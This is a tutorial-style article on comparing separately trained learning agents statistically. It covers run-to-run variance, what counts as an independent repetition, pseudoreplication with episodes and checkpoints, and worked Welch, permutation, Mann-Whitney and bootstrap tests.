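# Comparing separately trained learning agents from few training runs and generations

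## Trained agents, training runs and generations

A learning agent is a program, usually built on a neural network, that gets better at a task by acting and adjusting to the results. In reinforcement learning, the most common approach, the agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training changes the network so that later behaviour earns more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to control simulated robots, play board and video games and, more recently, operate software through a language model. They compare agents by their scores, usually to learn whether one way of training is better than another. But the scores also depend on luck, because training involves many random choices, and running the same training method twice produces two different agents.

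Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* how misleading comparisons based on few training runs can be. They trained one standard algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (score plotted against amount of training) within each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test seemed to confirm this (t = -9.09, p = 0.0016). Most of the papers they surveyed had averaged five runs or fewer.

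A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the values behind them, so its result depends on what counts as one value. Henderson and colleagues describe theirs as an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution", which suggests that they tested the two groups at many points along the learning curves and averaged the results. The reported figures support this reading. A single test of five runs against five with t = -9.09 would give a p-value between 0.00002 and 0.0008, depending on how unequal the spreads of the two groups are, and the reported 0.0016 lies outside that range. (In their supplement, where they compare different algorithms on the average returns of five runs each, t and p are consistent.) The p-value therefore does not measure how rarely chance would produce such a split, and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent evidence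 in any case. The test also covers only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so it cannot show how often the groups would separate this clearly.

A more modest finding survives. Seeds alone can open a gap between two five-run averages that a reader would mistake for a difference between algorithms. Studies from 2026 still find this problem, including *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) for simulated control tasks and *Why2Speak* (2026) for action policies that can abstain.

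### What happens in a training run

A training run is one complete execution of a training method from a fresh start. The method includes the algorithm, its settings, the environment and the length of training. In each run in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), the program fills a neural network with random weights and places the agent in a small grid world, where it has to find and pick up a red ball. The agent acts for 16 steps, and the program then adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. This cycle repeats for 200,000 steps, after which the program freezes the weights. The frozen network is the trained agent. In a separate evaluation stage, the agent plays 64 maps that it did not see in training, and its score is the share that it solves.

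Chance enters this process in several places, and *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the common ones. The initial weights are random. The agent explores by trying some actions at random to find out where they lead. Many algorithms also store past experience and draw small batches from it at random. The environment may have random starting positions or random events.

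Hardware is a last, less obvious source of variation between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and a graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel may not always use the same order. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes this mechanism, and *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that different processor designs can return different results for the same calculation. These differences are in the last digits, but training magnifies them. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a very different final model. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) includes 200 training runs with every seed fixed, done only to measure the remaining numerical noise.

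Reinforcement learning magnifies small differences partly because the agent generates its own training data, and the quality of those data depends on what the agent has already learned. An agent that happens to reach the goal early can learn from that success, while another with nearly the same weights may wander for thousands of steps without reaching it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the two main sources of variation, the initial weights and the stream of experience, to nature and nurture.

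Evidence from image-recognition networks suggests that controlling one source of variation, for instance by giving every run the same initial weights, does not remove most of the variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports experiments that varied only the initial weights, only the order of the data, or only the random alterations made to the training images. In full-length training, any one of these produced as much variation between runs as all three together. In short training, one source alone produced less variance than all three, by 25 to 40% after a single pass through the data and by 26% after four passes when only the initial weights varied.

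The random seed controls the part of the variation between training runs that comes from software. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated drone that learns to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical agents at every saved stage, and all five finished with a score of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Repeating a seed on a well-controlled system is thus a good check on the software, but it returns the same agent and adds no information about the method. Seed numbers are arbitrary labels, so a larger seed does not represent more of anything.

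For agents built on language models, a "fresh start" is usually narrower, because the runs begin from the same pretrained model. In the experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets only the starting values of a small set of added weights and the order of the training examples. The spread between such runs measures how much results vary when only the seed changes, which gives a baseline for judging any claimed improvement. It does not include the variation that repeating the pretraining could add.

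### The agent and the method that produced it

Testing whether one agent is better than another requires a different experiment from testing whether a method produces better agents. The first test concerns only two finished sets of weights, while the second concerns all the agents the method could produce, most of which nobody will ever train.

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual laboratory rat in a maze, and a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies of rat. Sending one rat through the maze a thousand times measures that rat very well, but it gives little information about the subspecies because that rat may be unusually quick or lazy. Only testing more rats can show whether it is.

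Both questions are legitimate. Someone choosing between two trained controllers for one particular drone cares about those two controllers, and should test both for longer. The problem arises when evidence about particular agents is used to draw a conclusion about methods. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often this goes wrong. Their networks labelled words in text and were not agents, but the same reasoning applies. For each of seven tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times with different seeds, then arbitrarily assigned half of the resulting models to "approach A" and half to a second, identical approach. They then compared one model from each side on the test data, as a typical paper would, using a standard significance test with a 0.05 threshold.

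Since the two approaches were the same, a suitable procedure should have declared a difference in at most 5% of comparisons. The procedure used declared one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. The significance test worked as intended, because it checks whether one model would probably keep its lead on further test sentences, and often one model really was better. But it would be a mistake to credit that lead to the approach, which was the same for both models.

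A little algebra shows why longer evaluation cannot stand in for more training runs. Let τ be the run-to-run variation, meaning the standard deviation of true agent quality across independent runs of one method. Let σ be the evaluation noise, meaning the standard deviation of the score when the same finished agent takes the same evaluation again. If a researcher trains n agents and evaluates each of them m times, the variance of the method's average score is

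τ²/n + σ²/(n × m)

Evaluating each agent more times raises m and shrinks only the second term, while training more agents raises n and shrinks both. Suppose τ is 8 points and σ is 6. Three runs with one evaluation each give an average that is typically off by about 5.8 points. Evaluating each of those three agents a hundred times lowers the error to 4.6, and further evaluation barely reduces it. Training three more agents instead, and evaluating all six once each, lowers it to 4.1.

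Measured values follow the same pattern. In the grid world described above, Reveron-Fonseca found that going from one evaluation per run to three reduced the number of runs needed to detect a five-point gap only from 43 to 36. Some work on language-model agents now reports evaluation noise and training noise separately. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated one trained model twice to see the evaluation noise, and ran nearly the same training pipeline three times to see the training noise.

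### Three meanings of "generation"

Researchers also count their experiments in generations, and they use the word for at least three different things.

The simplest kind of generation is a fresh batch of agents. A team trains twenty agents from random weights, later trains another twenty in the same way, and calls each batch a generation. The second batch uses nothing from the first, so the team has forty runs of one method, and the generation number only shows when each batch was trained.

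In an evolutionary algorithm, a generation is one pass through a loop in which the program scores a population of candidate networks, keeps the best, and makes slightly altered copies of them to form the next population. Applying this method to neural networks is called neuroevolution. The networks in generation 50 descend from those in generation 49, and the whole sequence, perhaps 500 generations long, is a single training run. A second run has to start from a new random population.

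"Generation" can also mean a link in a chain of learning, where new agents are trained on what older agents did, for example by imitating them, practising against them or studying their written solutions. The self-improvement methods that *Phantom Gains* (2026) audits are of this kind, since a language model learns from answers it produced itself. This sense is easy to confuse with the fresh cohort, because the new agents may well start from random weights even though they learn partly from older agents. A sequence of this kind is a lineage. Ten generations of one lineage are not ten repetitions, because an accident in the second can still affect the tenth.

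When a paper reports results "over five generations", it is worth checking whether each generation influenced the next. This can happen most obviously through weights, but also through training data, opponents and the choice of which agents to keep.

### The statistical vocabulary

The usual statistical terms take on specific meanings when the unit being counted is the training run. The drone example, in which five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, illustrates several of these terms.

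The *population* is every agent that the training method could produce, roughly one for each possible seed. The *sample* is the few agents actually trained, here five, and it matters only as evidence about the population.

The *mean* is the ordinary average, 18.08 here. It doesn't necessarily describe any actual agent. Patterson and colleagues used the DQN algorithm to train 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a toy task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The mean score was about -425, but the most likely score for an agent was about -450, and some agents scored about -250.

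The *standard deviation* measures how far individual agents typically fall from the mean. For the drone it was 1.27. The *standard error* measures how far the sample's mean is likely to be from the population's mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which for the drone's five runs is 1.27/√5, or 0.57. With 500 runs the standard error would fall to about 0.06, but the standard deviation would stay near 1.3 because the agents would vary as much as before. Papers print either quantity after a "±" sign, so the reader has to find out which one it is. Henderson and colleagues report 2201 ± 323 for one algorithm on HalfCheetah, where 323 is the standard error over five runs, so the standard deviation between agents was about 720. Tanaka and Mahmood consider it a misuse to report the standard error when the aim is to show variation. They warn that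 the standard deviation can also mislead, since on one pendulum task the range it covered left out the 30% of runs that had failed.

A *confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range for the true mean. It is usually the sample mean plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is about 2.0 with very many runs, 2.26 with ten, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. The drone's interval runs from 16.5 to 19.7. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true mean, provided the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

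The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no difference, for example that two methods produce equally good agents on average. It was true in the split-runs experiment because both groups came from the same algorithm.

The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. With small samples, it can be counted by hand. Suppose three runs of method A score 71, 74 and 78, and three runs of method B score 60, 63 and 69. If the methods do not differ, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores are labeled A. Only two of these separate the groups completely, with A holding either the three highest scores or the three lowest, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

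A *false positive* occurs when a test finds a difference where none exists. With the customary threshold of p < 0.05, this should happen in one comparison out of twenty when the methods are the same. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms on HalfCheetah with five seeds each and obtained p = 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points, which excludes zero. Both algorithms were the same code, according to the blog version of their tutorial, from the Flowers team at the French institute INRIA. The example also shows that a p-value is not the probability that two methods are the same, a common misreading, since p was 0.031 for two methods that were certainly identical.

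An *effect size* measures how big a difference is, which a p-value does not. Colas and colleagues use the term for the raw difference between two means, while many statisticians divide that difference by the standard deviation between runs to get a standardised effect size. In another example from the Flowers team, two variants of one algorithm averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The raw difference is 1,382 points, or about 1.2 when standardised. The standardised version is more useful for planning an experiment because it compares the difference with the noise that could hide it.

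*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If the better of two methods is ahead by one standard deviation (a standardised effect size of 1) and each method has five runs, a t-test at the 0.05 threshold will detect the difference only about 29% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" from an experiment of that size is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

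## What counts as an independent repetition

Standard errors, p-values and power all depend on the sample size. In a training experiment, a researcher could count training runs, saved copies of the network, test questions or episodes (single plays of the task from start to finish), and these counts may differ by a factor of a thousand. For a claim about a training method, the right sample size is the number of independent repetitions, meaning units whose results did not influence one another.

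Experimental biologists have the same problem, and their terms apply here. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, and the observational unit as the smallest entity that yields a measurement. Only experimental units add to the sample size. If the treatment is a training method, the experimental unit is a training run, and an episode is only a measurement of the agent that the run produced.

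### How training luck and episode luck combine

The variance formula from the previous section follows from this model. A researcher trains N agents with one method and has each play M episodes. Let μ be the average quality of the agents the method could produce. Agent i has true quality μ + aᵢ, where aᵢ is the luck of that training run, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Its score in episode j is μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where eᵢⱼ is the luck of that episode, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

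Now average the M episodes of agent i. The training luck aᵢ is the same in all of them, so averaging leaves it whole. The episode luck is different each time and partly cancels, which cuts its variance from σ² to σ²/M. The agent's average score therefore has a variance of τ² + σ²/M. Averaging over N independent agents divides this by N:

τ²/N + σ²/(N × M)

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) derive the same split between τ² and σ² for language-model agents that improve by rewriting their own prompts and tools. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) derive it for image classifiers, with test images in place of episodes. Neither derivation requires normally distributed scores.

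Suppose τ is 6 points and σ is 30 points per episode. Three ways of spending the effort compare as follows.

| Design | Episodes in total | τ²/N | σ²/(N × M) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs, 100 episodes each | 300 | 12 | 3 | 3.87 |
| 3 runs, 10,000 episodes each | 30,000 | 12 | 0.03 | 3.47 |
| 12 runs, 25 episodes each | 300 | 3 | 3 | 2.45 |

With three runs, a hundred times more evaluation lowers the standard error from 3.87 to 3.47, and further evaluation can't lower it below 6/√3, or 3.46. Twelve runs lower it to 2.45 with the same 300 total episodes as the smallest design. Even with perfect evaluation, matching that would take six runs.

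In some experiments, evaluation is exact. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) studies agents in small environments where a program can compute a finished agent's exact expected score, so σ is zero. It still uses 350 training seeds per condition, and its intervals reflect only differences between training runs.

Running more evaluation episodes per agent still improves precision. If training one agent costs as much as running c episodes, the number of episodes per agent that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is (σ/τ) × √c. In the example σ/τ is 5, so if training costs as much as 10,000 episodes, the best number is 500 episodes per agent. Beyond that, spending the money on another training run improves precision more.

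Many experiments have more than two levels. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) tests each trained agent in several environments, with several attempts in each. Each level adds a term to the variance of the overall mean: the run-level variance divided by the number of runs, the environment-level variance divided by the number of runs times environments, and the attempt-level variance divided by the total number of attempts. As with two levels, only adding runs shrinks every term.

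Dividing by N at the end of the derivation is valid only if the runs are independent. If training luck has correlation ρ between any two runs, the first term becomes τ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, which never falls below ρτ². With a correlation of 0.2, twelve runs average out training luck no better than four independent runs would. Such a correlation can arise when agents learn from earlier agents in a lineage, or when they are scored by playing one another.

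Runs may also share a starting point by design. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three reinforcement-learning runs for each of two methods. The runs differ in task order and in the random sampling of the agent's attempts, but all start from the same fine-tuned language model. One method keeps a bank of past solutions. Its runs begin with the same bank, and each then adds only solutions from its own history, so no run uses solutions another run has added. Each method therefore has three independent repetitions of the reinforcement-learning stage, but everything before that stage was done only once. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states that its fine-tuning runs are independent given the pretrained starting point, and that saved checkpoints, however many, do not count as pretraining seeds.

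### Pseudoreplication

If the researcher with three runs of 100 episodes pools all 300 episodes and treats them as independent, the total variance of an episode score is 36 + 900. Dividing it by 300 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.77, less than half the true value of 3.87. A 95% confidence interval built on 1.77 would contain the method's true mean only about 63% of the time. With 10,000 episodes per run, the true standard error is hardly smaller, but the same mistake gives a standard error of 0.18 and an interval that contains the true mean about 8% of the time.

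The dependence that causes this is too weak to notice in the raw scores, since two episodes by the same agent have a correlation of 36/936, or about 0.04. But each agent's 100 episodes share a small shift in score that does not average out over those episodes. The 300 episodes are therefore equivalent to about 62 episodes each played by a newly trained agent. Even if the three agents played more episodes, the equivalent number would never exceed 78.

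Ecologists and biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, counting dependent observations as if they were independent repetitions. Hurlbert's definition, which *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* quotes, also covers experiments that apply each treatment only once and then sample the result many times. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, took a random sample of animal studies that treated parents and measured the offspring, a design for which regulators give clear guidance on what to count. Only 22% of the studies had replicated the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and 32% gave too little information to judge. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it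 in another 36%.

In computing, the usual form is the one above, with many measurements from few runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error with n = 1,000,000. The student has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Episodes from one trained agent are likewise repeated observations of a single experimental unit.

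Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, are another source of false repetitions. A run that saves its agent 25 times near the end of training gives 25 scores, but those agents share their initial weights, their early experience and most of their training. Averaging the scores smooths out fluctuations within the run but doesn't remove the effect of chance differences between runs. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) handles this well. Each condition has three seeds, and the program tests the agent for 100 episodes after each of 100 training epochs. The paper averages epochs 76 to 100 within each seed, then reports the mean and standard deviation of the three averages. The sample size for each condition is therefore three, even though the results draw on 75 late checkpoints and 7,500 episodes.

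In neuroevolution, the independent repetition is the evolutionary run rather than the individual network, because one lucky network early on can leave descendants throughout the final population. Saad Saoud (2026), in *The Cost of Becoming*, uses the run as the unit in a study of simulated walking robots. The study compares ways of encoding a robot's controller in a genome, including a direct encoding and a developmental one that grows the controller in steps. Each encoding gets 30 runs, with 64 individuals evolving for 90 generations in each. Saad Saoud pairs the runs, so that run 7 of every encoding starts from the same genomes. The sample is therefore 30 pairs, although each encoding ends with 1,920 evolved controllers.

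Thirty pairs were enough to establish a difference in diversity but not in fitness. Developmental encoding gave a more diverse final population in all 30 pairs (p = 1.86 × 10⁻⁹, the smallest value the test can return with 30 pairs). The median difference in the fitness of the best final controller was 0.231 in favour of direct encoding, but the 95% interval ran from 0.342 in favour of direct encoding to 0.176 in favour of developmental encoding. If the analysis had counted individuals as independent repetitions, this uncertain difference might well have looked like a firm result.

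Test items cause the same problem for agents built on language models. *Why2Speak* trained a model to decide when to speak up in a conversation, with three runs under a reward for accuracy and three under a reward that also encouraged the model to depend on its written reasoning. It measured dependence as how often the decision changed when filler text replaced the whole reasoning, minus how often it changed when the second half was missing. Under the accuracy reward, this difference was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. Each was significant across the test items (p = 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025), so a team that had trained only one agent could have reported a significant difference in either direction.

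The item-level tests correctly showed that each of the three agents had the gap measured for it and that the agents differed. The paper instead takes the run as the unit, which gives an average gap of +0.029 for the accuracy reward and +0.084 for the other reward. The difference of 0.056 is about as large as its standard error.

The formula above assumes that each run draws its own episodes, but usually every run faces the same test items. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually easy questions, every run scores high, and adding runs does not average that away. Knopov and Shvai show that comparing two methods partly avoids this problem, because an effect common to both methods cancels in the difference. Any tendency of the particular items to suit one method remains. Runs on a single shared test set therefore support a claim about the difference between the methods on that test set, which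 is often what people want to know.

### What the claim is about

Episodes are not inherently pseudoreplicates, and biologists still argue over similar cases. Lazic and colleagues discuss an experiment in which each mouse receives each of two treatments twice and is measured after every treatment. They count four independent measurements per mouse. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to their article, objects that the four measurements share the mouse's genes, age and environment. Counting them as independent raises the rate of false positives if the experiment is meant to describe more than that one mouse.

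For trained agents, what counts as a repetition likewise depends on whether the claim is about an agent or a method. Episodes count when the claim is only about two finished agents. According to Zeng and colleagues, the variance σ² alone limits a judgement about one fixed version of an agent, while τ² + σ² limits a comparison of methods that produce a new version every time they run.

### One number per run

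The simplest remedy is to reduce each training run to one number, such as its mean score over all its episodes, and to do the statistics on those numbers. Krishnamachari recommends this as the safe default for students, and it also suits most comparisons of agents. The spread between run averages already includes both training and evaluation noise, so a valid interval doesn't require separate estimates of τ and σ. In the example, the run averages have a variance of τ² + σ²/M, or 36 + 9 = 45. Dividing 45 by three runs gives 15, the square of the correct standard error of 3.87.

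Having few runs also widens the confidence interval. With three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval in the example typically reaches about 17 points to either side of the mean. With twelve runs of 25 episodes, the multiplier is 2.20 and the interval reaches about 5 points. The pooled analysis of 300 episodes would have given 3.5 points.

Separate estimates of τ and σ are still useful for planning the next experiment. Zeng and colleagues estimate σ² from repeated evaluations of the same agent. To estimate τ², they subtract σ²/M, the part that evaluation noise contributes, from the variance of the run averages. In the example, this gives 45 − 9 = 36. The result can be negative when the run averages vary less than expected from evaluation noise alone. This happened in 9 of their 117 configurations, and they report τ as zero in those cases.

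### Resampling runs first, then episodes

A researcher may want to keep the episodes in the analysis, for instance because the final statistic combines scores from several test sets in a complicated way. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, recomputes the statistic each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. For nested data, the hierarchical bootstrap resamples runs first, then episodes within each sampled run.

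Leaving out the upper level gives misleading intervals. Knopov and Shvai simulated two identical methods and let agent quality vary strongly from run to run. A 95% interval that resampled only test items contained the true difference, zero, about 53% of the time, and it did no better with twelve runs than with two. Resampling runs as well raised this to 83.5% with two runs and to 94 or 95% with five to eight. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, where the omitted levels are scenarios and their configurations. Resampling only the repeated attempts gave an interval that contained the true value in 60% of simulations. Resampling every level gave an interval that contained it every time, so it was wider than necessary.

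What counts as an independent repetition can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) trains networks on long records of people and households, with five seeds. In one comparison, the estimated effect was +0.0037. Averaging over the seeds and resampling only households gave an interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075, a small positive effect. Resampling the seeds too gave an interval from −0.0031 to +0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

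With three runs, though, a hierarchical bootstrap has very few runs to resample. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare a new way of training language-model agents with a strong baseline, using three seeds in each of three text environments. They resample the three seeds with replacement, then resample the test items within each seed, and repeat this 10,000 times. The resulting 95% intervals for the improvement are 0.8 to 3.8 points in ALFWorld (household tasks), 0.9 to 4.2 in WebShop (online shopping) and 2.2 to 6.4 in ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). Ma and colleagues warn that with only three seeds the bootstrap distribution is discrete and the intervals' coverage is approximate.

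Three draws from three runs can produce only ten different sets: each run once, one run twice plus one of the others (six ways), or the same run three times (three ways). Ten thousand repetitions reuse these ten sets and add only variation from the test items. The set that contains the worst run three times has a 1 in 27 chance of being drawn, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. If evaluation noise is small, the interval therefore extends only from the worst run to the best run. When agent quality varies symmetrically around its mean, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

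Ma and colleagues publish per-seed scores, so the two kinds of interval can be compared. In WebShop their method beat the baseline by 2.40, 3.43 and 1.37 points. An interval computed from one number per run with the multiplier of 4.30 runs from −0.2 to 5.0, which includes zero, while the bootstrap interval starts at 0.9. In ScienceWorld the bootstrap interval is the wider one, at 2.2 to 6.4 compared with 3.1 to 5.3. The bootstrap can come out too wide because the run scores already contain evaluation noise and the second stage of resampling adds it again. With so few runs, the endpoints of either interval deserve little trust. Ma and colleagues put the most weight on their method winning all nine comparisons of seed and environment.

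### Why runs of one method differ

Reducing τ would help a great deal because it limits how small the error can get, but the evidence does not identify a single random choice that causes most of the spread and could be held constant. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, runs that differed only in their initial weights spread more than runs that differed only through the graphics processor, and the difference was significant at the 0.1 threshold. The spread of runs that differed only in exploration fell in between and was not significantly different from that of the first group. Random choice of training batches gave the largest variance in the best score reached, but a single outlying network caused it.

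*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) started two runs from each of ten combinations of initial weights and early experience, leaving all later randomness independent. The correlation between the final scores of paired runs was very small on every task, so the shared start did little to determine the outcome. This fits the earlier evidence from image-recognition networks that any source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge.

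This also limits the benefit of giving both methods the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that pairing helps only to the extent that the two methods' results rise and fall together from seed to seed. They may do so in simulators where the seed gives both methods the same world. But if two runs of the same algorithm from the same initial weights hardly correlate, two different algorithms with the same seed are unlikely to.

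When agents improve through repeated selection, evaluation noise (σ) during training can turn into run-to-run variation (τ). Zeng and colleagues followed two methods that rewrite an agent's instructions in rounds and keep whichever version scores higher. All runs began with the same instructions, so τ was zero at the start. In each round the noisy score sometimes favoured a worse version. Different runs made different mistakes and later rounds built on them, so by the last round τ was about 2 to 5 percentage points.

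The spread between runs also depends on the algorithm and the task. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 agents per task on 59 simulated control tasks for each of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and later added TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which plan with a learned model of the environment. They measured spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the task's score range. On the 21 tasks that all four algorithms could learn to some degree, the average gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. In their image-classification experiments, the gap was never more than 5%. Adding normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a steady range, narrowed the spread for PPO but left it about the same or made it larger for SAC. A value of τ from one algorithm is therefore a poor guide to τ for another.

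The results are often not normally distributed either. About a third of the results for PPO and SAC were compatible with a normal distribution. The rest were skewed or had two peaks, usually because some runs learned the task and others did not. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* also found tasks where a few runs that failed completely accounted for most of the variance. The formula τ²/N still holds, but a small sample can miss the failures. On the pendulum task where 30% of PPO runs failed, three runs would include no failure 34% of the time, and five runs 17% of the time. The researcher would then see a high mean and a small spread, and could not tell from the data that either was wrong.

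## Testing whether two sets of training runs differ

With one number per training run, comparing two methods means comparing two short lists. Suppose a researcher trains five agents with method A and five with method B, each from its own seed, and gets these scores:

A: 62, 71, 55, 68, 64 (mean 64)

B: 70, 78, 61, 75, 66 (mean 70)

B's average is 6 points higher than A's, but A's runs span 16 points and B's span 17, so luck could easily produce a gap that large. The usual tests differ in how they calculate the probability of such a gap arising by chance.

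### Welch's t-test

A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the standard error of that gap. The classic version assumes both methods have the same run-to-run variation, which is rarely safe when the methods are different algorithms. Welch's version does not make that assumption.

The calculation starts with the variance of each list. The squared distances from the mean add up to 150 for A and 186 for B. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives variances of 37.5 and 46.5, or standard deviations of 6.1 and 6.8. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

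√(37.5/5 + 46.5/5) = √16.8 = 4.10

The t-statistic is then 6/4.10 = 1.46, so the gap is about one and a half standard errors wide.

To judge whether 1.46 is large, the test needs to allow for the fact that 4.10 is itself a rough estimate from ten numbers. The degrees of freedom measure how much information lies behind that estimate. For Welch's test they come from this formula:

(7.5 + 9.3)² / (7.5²/4 + 9.3²/4) = 7.9

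Here 7.5 and 9.3 are the two variances, each divided by five, the number of runs per method. With five runs per method, the result is 8 if the two lists have equal variance and falls towards 4 if nearly all the variance comes from one of them.

If the methods did not differ and the scores were normally distributed, a t-statistic at least as far from zero as 1.46 would occur about 18% of the time with 7.9 degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.18. The 95% confidence interval uses a multiplier of 2.31 and runs from about -3.5 to 15.5, so the data are compatible with A being 3 points better and with B being 15 points better. The interval is more useful than the p-value here because readers can easily mistake "p = 0.18" for evidence that the methods are equal.

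### Relabelling the runs

The permutation test does not rely on a bell-shaped curve. It counts relabellings of the runs, the same method that earlier gave p = 0.10 for three runs against three. Its null hypothesis is that A and B produce agents of the same quality, with the same spread. There are 252 ways to assign five A labels and five B labels to the ten runs. The averages differ by 6 points or more in 48 of them, including the actual labelling, with 24 in each direction. The p-value is therefore 48/252, or 0.19.

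This agrees closely with Welch's 0.18, but the permutation test, unlike the t-test, has a lower limit on its p-value. The most extreme result is complete separation, where every run of one method beats every run of the other. With equal group sizes, two labellings produce complete separation, one for each direction, so the p-value cannot fall below two divided by the number of labellings.

| Runs per method | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p-value |
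|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs each, no result, however lopsided, can reach the 0.05 threshold. With four, only complete separation can.

Some papers get below the limit by adding runs to one side and using a one-sided test. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), on safer reinforcement learning in simulated driving, compares five runs of its main method with three runs of each baseline. There are 56 ways to split eight scores into five and three, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/56, or 0.018. The paper notes that a result of 0.018 only means that the two groups are perfectly separated. A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher fixed the direction beforehand, as this paper did through pre-registration. The smallest possible p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gap, since baselines that lose by one point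 or by fifty give the same 0.018.

For larger experiments, programs often draw a random set of relabellings instead of listing them all. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that software often then reports the p-value as b/m, where m is the number of random relabellings and b is the number that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. This formula gives zero when b is zero, but a p-value can't be zero because the real labelling is always one of the possibilities. They recommend (b + 1)/(m + 1) instead. With 20 random relabellings and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected formula gives false positives in 2 out of 21 comparisons, or 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that adding the original labelling to the random ones makes the test exact again under suitable conditions. Few comparisons of agents need random relabellings,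 because even ten runs per method have only 184,756 labellings, which a laptop can list in seconds.

### Counting wins

The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses only the order of the scores. It compares every run of B with every run of A and counts how often B wins. Here B wins 18 of the 25 pairs (72%), whereas two identical methods would average 12.5 wins each. Of the 252 possible labellings, 78 give a count at least as lopsided, so p is 0.31. B would have needed to win at least 23 pairs for p to fall below 0.05.

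The Mann-Whitney result is weaker than the other two because the test ignores how far apart the scores are. B's two best runs beat A's best by 4 and 7 points, but beating a run by 7 points counts the same as beating it by 1. This also protects the test from outliers. If B's best score were 780 instead of 78, the Mann-Whitney result would not change, but Welch's p-value would rise from 0.18 to 0.36, because the huge score would increase the spread by a larger factor than the difference in means.

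### The bootstrap interval

Many papers on learning agents use the bootstrap, which the previous section described for nested data. For two lists, the bootstrap repeatedly resamples A's five scores and B's five separately and records the difference between the averages each time. The percentile interval is the middle 95% of these differences. For the worked data, it runs from about -1.2 to 13.2 and is a quarter narrower than Welch's interval.

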